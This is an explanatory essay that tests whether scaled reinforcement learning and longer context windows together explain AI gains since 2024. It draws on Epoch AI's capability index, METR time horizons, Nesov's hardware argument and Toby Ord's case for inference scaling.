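# Whether scaled reinforcement learning and longer context windows together explain recent AI progress, and how far the labs differ

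## What the claim says, and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved quickly since 2024, most visibly at programming, mathematics and long tasks done with little supervision. One explanation is that most of this improvement came from two changes that all the leading developers, or labs, have made. The labs began to use scaled reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error on very large numbers of tasks whose results a computer can check. They also lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to this explanation, the labs differ mainly in when they made the changes.

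The explanation bundles three claims:

(a) Scaled reinforcement learning and longer context caused most of the recent gains.

(b) They did so jointly, so that the two together yielded more than the sum of what each would have yielded alone.

(c) Differences between labs are small beside this shared movement, and they are mostly delay.

Evidence for one of these does little to support the others. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip and AI industries, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to further training on a single underlying model. That supports half of (a) for one lab, but does not cover context length. The article also credits Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from the earlier stage of training.

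Claim (b) has a precise form. Write S for a model's score on some measure. There is a joint effect if

S(both) − S(neither) > [S(reinforcement learning only) − S(neither)] + [S(long context only) − S(neither)].

A clean test needs four otherwise identical versions of one model: one with scaled reinforcement learning, one with a longer context window, one with both, and one with neither. Labs do not release such sets commercially, so most of the evidence is indirect.

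For (c), if a lab is merely late, its progress curve should look like the leader's shifted to the right. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern. It reports that each lab's progress sped up about twofold once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that Anthropic's speedup may be the same one arriving later. If a lab had made both changes and still trailed on some kinds of task, that would count against (c), even if its average lag were short.

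### How a model is made and used

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts these weights. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After trillions of tokens the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal about language, code and the world, but does not yet work well as an assistant.

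Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each actual next token. If the model assigned "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1, the negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is about 1.53. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster would score zero. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 4.6, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four or five equally likely tokens.

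Pretraining loss matters to the dispute because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). If a model gets much better while its base model's loss stays the same, the improvement came from something other than pretraining. Loss is harder to compare across labs because it varies with the test data and with how a model splits text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's published figures, which have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, come from a held-out sample of the company's own code, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They allow comparisons among OpenAI's models but are of little use for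 assessing other labs' models.

Developers call the training stages that follow pretraining "post-training". In part of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers. The claim concerns another part, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, often called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR).

In an example coding task, a model has to repair a small program that sorts dates wrongly. It gets the program's files, a written instruction and a way to run code, but it can't see the tests used to grade its work. It reads the files, writes out some reasoning, edits a function, runs the program, reads the error message and edits again. When it stops, a checking program runs the hidden tests and issues a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

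In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failed one is 0.25 below it. The training program then changes the weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences.

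The model learns to reason without being shown how. Habits such as splitting a problem into steps, checking a result or abandoning a dead end become more common because attempts that contain them pass more often. The method has two limits that come up throughout the debate. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above the average and the weights receive no useful signal, so the base model must already succeed sometimes. Every task also needs a reliable checker. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but SemiAnalysis reports that developers must build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Checkable tasks are easier to build in programming and mathematics, the fields where Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* locates the recent speedup. "Scaled" reinforcement learning means training on a very large number of tasks and spending a substantial share of the training computation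 on them.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so information about the current task has to be in the context window. The window holds the user's instructions, the model's reasoning so far and whatever its tools return, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test. A model that works as an agent, taking one action after another towards a goal, fills the window quickly. When the window is full, the system around the model must drop or summarise earlier material, a step called compaction, and details can get lost.

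Window sizes are partly a product decision. Towards AI's *TAI #205* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, with a window of 400,000 tokens in the company's coding tool, Codex, and one million for developers who connect to the model directly. Advertised size also differs from usable context, the length up to which a model still works reliably with the window's contents. The window also limits training, because a practice attempt at a long task has to fit into it unless the developer trains the model with compaction. This limit is the most direct reason to expect the joint effect in (b).

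### The capability index and the time horizon

Researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark can't distinguish between weak models that all score near zero, or between strong ones that all score near 100%. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within one to three years, which is too short for a study of trends since 2024.

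Epoch AI, a research institute, tries to get round this with a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The predicted score depends on ability minus difficulty, and it is 50% when the two are equal. The slope determines how fast the score rises as ability passes difficulty. In the paper's units, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 4, the formula predicts about 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

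A computer estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, starting them all at zero and adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If some models have scores on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one, those scores fix the distance between the two, so models tested on only one of them can be placed on the same scale. The index can therefore outlast any single benchmark, as long as new ones keep arriving and some models are tested on both old and new.

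The public version, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Dividing the gap between two labs by the frontier's yearly rise gives the lag in years. In the 2025 paper's units, the frontier rose by 0.55 a year and the ten best models were within about 0.2 of one another, which is a little over four months of progress.

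The index is a weak test of claim (c) because one number cannot show a difference in kind. Ho and colleagues found what they call weak evidence of specialisation in their formula's errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, much as the size of a ten-point step in IQ does, so a bend in the curve may partly reflect the measuring method.

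The time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a more intuitive unit. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how it is calculated. Researchers record how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance crosses a threshold, usually 50%. At that threshold, a five-hour horizon means that the model has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert five hours. It does not mean that the model works for five hours. The horizon is much shorter at a stricter threshold.

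METR's original suite, mostly of software tasks, is now largely saturated. In March 2026, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had few tasks that long, and that METR had estimated the human time for many of them without measuring it. METR's November 2026 update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Horizon figures for 2024 and 2025 are therefore more reliable than the old suite's figures for 2026.

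The two measures largely agree. Across the models that have both, the ECI accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Because the ECI tracks the logarithm of the horizon, the two measures can give different answers about a joint effect, so a claim under (b) has to specify the scale. Suppose reinforcement learning alone would raise a model's horizon from one hour to three, long context alone would raise it to two, and both together would raise it to six. In hours, the combined gain is five and the separate gains add up to three, so there is a joint effect. In ECI points, the separate gains are about 8 and 5 and the combined gain is about 13, so there is no joint effect.

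### The rival explanations and the problem of attribution

One rival explanation is inference scaling, the idea that models give better answers mainly because they use more computation when answering, especially by writing out longer reasoning first. The other is better pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, states its central idea most directly in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that the many other methods in use are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

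These causes are hard to separate because they arrived close together and affect one another. Reinforcement learning teaches models to write longer reasoning, so a reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in both training and thinking time. Longer reasoning also takes up room in the context window. Base models changed as well. *My picture of the present in AI*, a set of informed guesses from April 2026, describes the gains of 2025 as concentrated on skills that suit reinforcement learning. It predicts that the next models from Anthropic and OpenAI will owe much more to pretraining, and that better base models will multiply what reinforcement learning achieves. If that is right, "most of the gains" in (a) has no unique meaning, because when two factors multiply, taking away either one can remove more than half of the total.

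Release dates are also an imperfect guide to causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is what one would expect if the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The timing of a sudden improvement may then reflect when an obstacle went away, and the ideas behind the improvement may be much older.

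Better records would settle some of this, but labs rarely publish how much computation they used at each stage of training, on which data, or how it affected loss. Access to internal evidence has not resolved it either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence on the related question of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and even people who saw that material in full could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

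## The case that reinforcement learning and long context explain the gains together

No one appears to have published this explanation in full. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling on LessWrong, comes closest in a series of comments from 2025 and 2026. Nesov attributes the fast progress of 2025 to the growth of reinforcement learning, and argues that new hardware makes much longer contexts affordable and that reinforcement learning may be what gets models to work well across them. The version here is a reconstruction that combines these comments with evidence from other writers, and it is a stronger claim than Nesov's. Nesov gives larger base models part of the credit for the best models of late 2025, and expects the acceleration to be a one-time effect.

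The growth of reinforcement learning is the best-documented part of this case. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the increase in reinforcement learning computation between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 at more than tenfold, and describes a similar leap from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of what its pretraining had taken. By mid-2025, Nesov guessed that Grok 4, and possibly GPT-5, had received almost as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. These figures come from different labs' models, so they don't form a single trend, but they make reinforcement learning an obvious candidate to explain a speedup in the same period.

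In his talk *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, the programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using reinforcement learning to improve their models' code, especially inside Codex and Claude Code, the programs through which the models read files and run commands. He says the results became apparent in November 2025, when coding agents went from often working to mostly working, which was good enough for daily use. In the same month, the informal title of best model passed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and then Claude Opus 4.5. Willison grants that this ranking rested mostly on impressions. Still, the labs can't be far apart if they overtake one another within weeks. Willison does not mention context length.

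If the labs differ mainly by delay, one possible cause is the time a company needs to turn an idea into a frontier model, even after the idea has become clearly worthwhile. Nesov suggests this in a comment on ryan_greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), and proposes estimating that time from the chatbots that OpenAI's competitors built before reasoning models existed. On this reading, a lab can have all the necessary knowledge and still be a release or two behind.

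### How far Dario Amodei agrees

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed several parts of this explanation in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that performance rises with the logarithm of the time spent on reinforcement learning, so each doubling adds about the same amount, and that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks beyond mathematics contests. He called long context "an engineering and inference problem" rather than a research problem. A developer has to train the model at the greater length and then have enough memory to serve it.

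Patel objected that context windows had stayed in roughly the same range since GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000 tokens, and that people report worse results when a model has to consider much more than that. Amodei replied that this can happen when a lab trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. If that is the cause, more training at full length should fix it.

Amodei also came close to a joint claim, but he divided the causes differently. He said that the general abilities models acquire in training, together with what they learn from the material in their context, may be enough to reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Training here includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Amodei said that pretraining was still yielding gains, and he saw no difference in principle between how the two stages come to generalise. He was also forecasting where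 current methods will lead, so his claim doesn't establish what caused the gains since 2024.

Amodei contradicts claim (c), about the labs. He said Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even at different types of coding. He was explaining why AI companies can expect to keep their profit margins, so he had a commercial reason to stress the differences. Even allowing for that, the interview supports the parts of the explanation but not the full claim that reinforcement learning and long context together explain the gains.

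### Why each change should make the other worth more

A base model learns mostly from finished text. The web has many working programs but relatively few records of the hours of failed attempts behind them. A base model with a million-token window has therefore had little practice at, for example, noticing that an error message it read 600,000 tokens ago explains the current failure. Nesov comments that contexts this long "don't really work after pretraining", but that reinforcement learning might make them work.

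Reinforcement learning could teach a model to use earlier parts of a long context in the same way that it teaches other habits. If the model went back to the early error message in most of the attempts that pass on a long repair job, looking back becomes more common. Recovering from mistakes also becomes more common, because an attempt that contains a mistake and its repair can still earn the full reward.

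The context window, in turn, limits what reinforcement learning can teach. If every attempt at a task runs out of context before finishing, usually none earns a reward and the model learns nothing. A short window therefore keeps the model from learning long tasks, however much computation the lab spends. Reinforcement learning also trains models to reason at greater length, and that reasoning has to fit in the window.

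Longer context windows can matter even though models write far less than the windows hold, because agents read much more than they write. Nesov observes that in late 2025 a single chain of reasoning mostly ran to between 20,000 and 50,000 tokens, while windows of a million tokens were already available. Nesov also notes that 98% of the tokens Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were input. That figure overstates how much new material agents read, because an agent usually resubmits its whole history at every step and the count includes it each time. Still, it suggests that any effect of context length would appear mainly in long agent tasks, and much less in single hard questions.

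Long context might also substitute for learning on the job. Nesov assumes that a person reads or thinks about 40,000 tokens' worth a day, so a month of experience is 1.2 million tokens and three years are about 44 million. Amodei made the same point about a company's codebase, which a new employee might need six months to understand, whereas a model reads it into its context window and starts work. Nesov offers the longer spans as a possibility for future models, so they support claims about future gains more than claims about past ones.

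Nesov also raised a doubt about the reinforcement learning half. Nesov's 2025 post *Slowdown After 2028* mentions signs that current reasoning training might mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. This would not refute claim (a), because an ability is useful only if it can be drawn out. But pretraining would deserve more of the credit, and reinforcement learning could run out of hidden abilities to draw out.

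### An experiment that varies both

Few public experiments vary the amount of reinforcement learning and the permitted response length together. Khatri and colleagues ran one on a model with 8 billion weights, small by commercial standards. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems and kept 1,000 others for testing. Every 100 training steps, they had the model try each test problem 16 times and recorded the average pass rate. In the standard setting, the model could write about 14,000 tokens per attempt, most of them reasoning. If the reasoning ran too long, the training program inserted a sentence to tell the model that time was up and it should now answer. In the comparison run, the limit was 32,000 tokens.

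They describe each run by a curve that links the pass rate R to the computation C spent on reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches as computation grows. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The longer allowance lowered B and raised C_mid, so the model learned more slowly at first, but it also raised A. With enough computation, the 32,000-token run overtook the run with the shorter allowance on both the held-out problems and separate benchmarks.

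A hypothetical example shows why this is a joint effect in the sense of claim (b). Suppose two runs both start at a pass rate of 20%. The short run has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid = 1 and B = 2, and the long run has a ceiling of 66%, with C_mid = 2 and B = 1.5. After 2 units of computation, the short run reaches 52% and the long run 43%. After 20 units, they reach 60% and 65%. Compared with the short run at 2 units, more reinforcement learning alone raises the pass rate by 8 points, more length alone lowers it by 9, and both together raise it by about 13. A lab that tested longer attempts with little computation would conclude that they lower the pass rate.

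The real experiment follows the same pattern, but it supports only limited conclusions. It covers mathematics problems that the model answers in one go, whereas the argument for long context is strongest for agents. Both allowances fit easily into the context windows of 2024, so the experiment tests the length of attempts, not million-token contexts. If the model had the same allowance in the tests as in training, which is the natural reading, part of the gain may come from thinking longer during the tests, and that part would support the rival explanation.

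Length was only one of several things that affected the ceiling. Larger batches of problems also raised it, and in an earlier version of the recipe, a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling and needed only a sixth of the small model's reinforcement learning computation to surpass it. Khatri and colleagues' experiments therefore also provide evidence for the pretraining explanation.

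### Steps, reliability and room

A simple calculation shows how large a joint effect could be for agents. Suppose that a task consists of steps, that each step uses 1,000 tokens, and that one failed step ruins the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. That chance falls to 50% at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the length rises to about 693 steps. The context window sets a separate limit. At 1,000 tokens per step, a 50,000-token window holds 50 steps and a million-token window holds 1,000. The model can go only as far as the lower of the two limits.

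| Reliability per step | 50,000-token window | 1,000,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 steps (the window is the limit) | 69 steps (reliability is the limit) |
| 99.9% | 50 steps (the window is the limit) | 693 steps (reliability is the limit) |

If reinforcement learning raises reliability and longer context enlarges the window, reinforcement learning alone adds no steps, longer context alone adds 19, and the two together add 643. The combined effect is also larger than the separate effects would predict when the gains are measured as ratios. Reinforcement learning alone multiplies task length by 1, longer context alone by 1.4, and the two together by almost 14. If we use the number of steps as a proxy for the time horizon and count five ECI points per doubling, the gains are 0 points from reinforcement learning alone, about 2 from longer context alone, and about 19 from both.

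The same arithmetic may help explain why coding agents seemed to become useful suddenly. If a 100-step task fits in the context window, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing it, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. A barely noticeable improvement at each step can therefore make an agent that usually fails succeed most of the time.

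The result depends heavily on the size of the starting context window. The table starts at 50,000 tokens, just below the reliability limit, which makes reinforcement learning alone appear to add nothing. GPT-4 Turbo already had a window of 128,000 tokens in 2023. Starting from that size, higher reliability alone takes the model from 69 steps to 128, longer context alone adds nothing, and both together still reach 693. For a model that already had a million usable tokens, reinforcement learning would account for the entire gain. The example shows that a joint effect is possible, but its size in practice depends on which limit was holding the models back.

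It also assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally hard and that no error can be repaired. Real agents do repair errors, and this may be much of what reinforcement learning teaches them. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten is in effect as reliable as one that is right 99.9% of the time. Over 693 steps, it makes about seven mistakes. If dealing with each one takes ten extra steps, that adds about 70 steps, or 70,000 tokens, which is more than the smaller window can hold. Repair therefore strengthens the case that reinforcement learning and long context produce the gains together.

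Compaction weakens this argument. The table assumes that an agent must stop when its window is full, but an agent can summarise its earlier work and continue. Suppose it does this every 50 steps and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping everything that matters. With the small window, the model then reaches about 63 steps at 99% reliability and about 350 at 99.9%. Reinforcement learning alone now multiplies the length of task by more than five, and the million-token window only doubles that, to 693 steps. Better summaries would reduce the window's effect further.

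The last assumption is that a model works as well with a full window as with an empty one. Tests of usable context cast doubt on this. If reliability falls as the window fills, longer context helps less than the table suggests, though Amodei expects training at full length to fix this.

### Why both changes could arrive at once

Nesov attributes both changes to hardware. A model uses every earlier token in its context to generate each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, the system stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token at every layer. Amodei told Patel that long contexts are hard to serve because this store, the KV cache, has to be held in the chips' memory.

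Its size is easy to work out. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values. Each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A context of 50,000 tokens takes 16 GB and a context of a million takes 328 GB. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 GB in all and must hold the model's weights as well, so a single user with a full million-token context would occupy half of the machine's memory. Many newer models share or compress the cache and need less, but it still grows with every token.

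Nesov's argument depends on how much memory a tightly linked group of chips has. The links within such a group are so fast that it works almost like one very large chip. Nvidia's eight-chip servers each have about 1 TB. Its GB200 and GB300 racks, which data centres began installing in large numbers in 2025, each link 72 chips and have 14 to 20 TB. Google's Ironwood processors, part of a large buildout in 2026, have about 50 TB per 256-chip group.

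The size of the group matters because each group normally keeps its own copy of the weights. Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the cache is as above. Nine of the eight-chip servers with the most memory, 1.44 TB each, have 72 chips and 13 TB in total. After storing the weights, each server has 0.44 TB left, enough for one context of a million tokens, so the nine servers can serve nine such contexts. A 72-chip rack with 14 TB stores the weights once and has 13 TB left, enough for 39. The rack therefore serves about four times as many long contexts with the same number of chips and nearly the same total memory.

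The larger groups help reinforcement learning for the same reason. Training by trial and error requires the model to generate enormous numbers of attempts, so a model that is slow and expensive to serve is also slow and expensive to train this way. Nesov sees GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 without a reasoning version, as an example, arguing that it was too big for the eight-chip servers then available. On this account, longer contexts and heavier reinforcement learning of large models became practical together because both needed the same machines, which reached different labs at different times.

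OpenAI trained o1 and o3 before the new racks were available in quantity, so the new hardware does not explain how the acceleration began. The tenfold growth in reinforcement learning between the two models happened on older machines. Nesov allows for this, explaining that labs started with smaller models, which permit faster experiments, and went through the early increases quickly. The new machines would then explain how labs could extend the method to larger models and longer attempts.

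They also made larger base models practical. Nesov thinks Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, were probably the first models to combine full-scale reinforcement learning with much more pretraining than GPT-4 had received. If memory was the common cause, it enabled reinforcement learning at scale, longer context and more pretraining at about the same time, but the reconstruction attributes the gains only to the first two. A speedup that coincides with the new hardware therefore doesn't favor reinforcement learning and long context over better pretraining as the explanation.

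A reply to Nesov questions whether the size of the group was ever such a firm limit. DeepSeek served its V3 model, released in December 2024, on units of at least 40 linked servers with 320 chips in total. If these were Nvidia's H800s, one unit had 25.6 TB of memory, according to the reply, which is more than a GB300 rack has. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a few of its many specialised parts for each token. DeepSeek could place these parts on different servers and send each token's data to the ones it needed, over links much slower than those inside a group.

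Nesov answers that spreading a model over a few groups is fine, but that relying on the slower links to spread it over many is likely to reduce performance and raise costs. Nesov thinks the design constraints DeepSeek accepted probably can't hold for the largest models. That may be right, but it rests on engineering judgement, and Nesov gives no measurements. DeepSeek's example at least shows that a lab could use clever design to work around small groups before the large ones arrived. Memory per group is therefore better understood as affecting the price of long contexts and long training attempts, and a gradual fall in that price does not mean progress had to speed up at a particular date.

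## The case that longer thinking explains most of the gains

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of much longer reasoning, and that most of the improvement comes from the extra reasoning. He describes longer thinking as giving a model more time to solve a problem rather than more intelligence. A lab pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, but it pays for the extra reasoning tokens each time the model answers. If a gain depends on 30 times as many tokens, every answer at that level costs about 30 times as much.

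### The slopes of OpenAI's curves

Ord's first set of evidence comes from the launch of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* included two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a qualifying contest for the US mathematics olympiad. One plots the score against reinforcement learning compute and the other against the compute used to answer. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and on both graphs the points lie close to a straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of Ord's essay, reproduces a labelled copy, which confirms that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase.

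Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so inference added 30 points per step and reinforcement learning about 16.5, which Ord treats as half. The climb from 20% to 80% then takes

60 / 30 = 2 steps, or 10² = 100 times the inference compute,

60 / 15 = 4 steps, or 10⁴ = 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

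More generally, thinking k times as long gives the same gain as k² times the reinforcement learning. Ten times the reinforcement learning therefore gives the same gain as thinking about three times as long (√10 ≈ 3.2).

The 10,000 figure is sensitive to rounding. Using 16.5 points per step gives about 4,300. If the lines are the middle parts of S-shaped curves, as Ord presumes, the same readings give about 11,000. OpenAI's graph for o1 and its successor o3, on another version of AIME, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps of training. That implies a factor of about 7,400 if the trend is a straight line and 4,500 if it is an S-curve. The graphs support a factor in the thousands, and 10,000 is near the top of the range.

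Ord also checks the rule against token use. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times the reinforcement learning of o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark. But Ord uses the rule to infer that GPT-5 had ten times as much training as o3, so this comparison can't confirm the rule. In both comparisons, any gain from a better underlying model would also count as a gain from reinforcement learning.

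Part of the shallow slope may arise because attempts tend to get longer as reinforcement learning proceeds. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would if attempts stayed the same length. A lab that held length down could recover some of the lost slope.

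A shallow slope can also produce a large contribution if the lab has moved far enough along the curve, and reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. Ord estimated in November 2025 that labs had already scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By the k² rule, a millionfold increase gives the same gain as thinking a thousand times as long.

Reinforcement learning was also cheap to scale at first. If a lab has spent 100 units on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises its total training cost from 101 to 110. Getting the same gain from longer thinking triples the cost of every answer. Once reinforcement learning has also grown to 100 units, the next tenfold increase raises the training cost from 200 to 1,100. Ord's forecast that cheap gains from reinforcement learning will soon run out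 depends on this rise in cost, and it is compatible with large gains from training until then.

### How much of the gain comes from length

The slopes compare how much compute each kind of scaling needs for a given gain. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an essay Ord published earlier the same autumn, divides up an actual improvement. It compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the model it was probably built from, the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already a finished assistant, so the comparison measures the step to a reasoning model and leaves out earlier post-training.

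Epoch AI had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with several limits on its thinking. Ord fitted a line to the scores against the logarithm of output length and looked at how far below the line the older model fell. That gap is the gain from training when output length is equal, and the rest of the improvement, up to the score with the longest outputs, is the gain from length.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from length |
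|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the older model's on MATH and more than ten times as long on GPQA Diamond. The 92% is the least reliable of the three shares, because a straight line can't describe scores close to 0% or 100%. Ord concedes this and reports that the gain at equal length is still much the smaller part of the total when he uses an S-shaped curve.

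In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already studied the same two models and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. They measured the gain as how many times as much pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score. To estimate this, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of models in the same family, read off the compute that matched the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the older model's compute. For Claude, the estimated gain was around tenfold, with a range from one to a hundred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved roughly half of the improvement with its extended thinking switched off.

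The estimates differ mainly because a model with extended thinking switched off can still write a lot. In that mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg acknowledge the problem but count those tokens as part of training, whereas Ord counts them as length.

Ord's figures show how much this matters. On MATH, a gain of 28 points over a 30-fold increase in length is about 19 points per tenfold step, so writing two to three times as much adds 6 to 9 points. If those points are credited to training, it accounts for 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or 34% to 44%. Training's share becomes 56% to 67% on GPQA Diamond, assuming a tenfold increase in length, and 27% to 37% on Mock AIME, using Ord's 30 points per tenfold step. The average over the three benchmarks is 40% to 50%, close to Ho and Berg's half. The two analyses also use different units,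 but they disagree mostly about whether the gains from those extra tokens count as training or as longer thinking.

Neither label shows what would have happened without the training. Testing that requires a fourth result, the older model's score when it writes 30 times as much. If the older model gained nothing on MATH from the extra length, the joint effect of training and length would be 34 − 6 − 0 = 28 points, all that Ord credits to length. If it gained 10 points, the joint effect would still be 18. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning taught the model to use the longer chains productively. The 82% is therefore the share of the gain that users get only by paying for more tokens, and much of it might not exist without reinforcement learning.

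### Replies to Ord

The k² rule can hold only while both kinds of compute are still helping. It implies that a model could make up for 10,000 times less reinforcement learning by thinking 100 times as long, but a model's score usually levels off as it thinks longer, and training can raise that level. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies to Ord that scaled reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before however long they thought, including many of METR's. Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that models usually need long outputs for these new tasks, and those outputs still cost money to generate.

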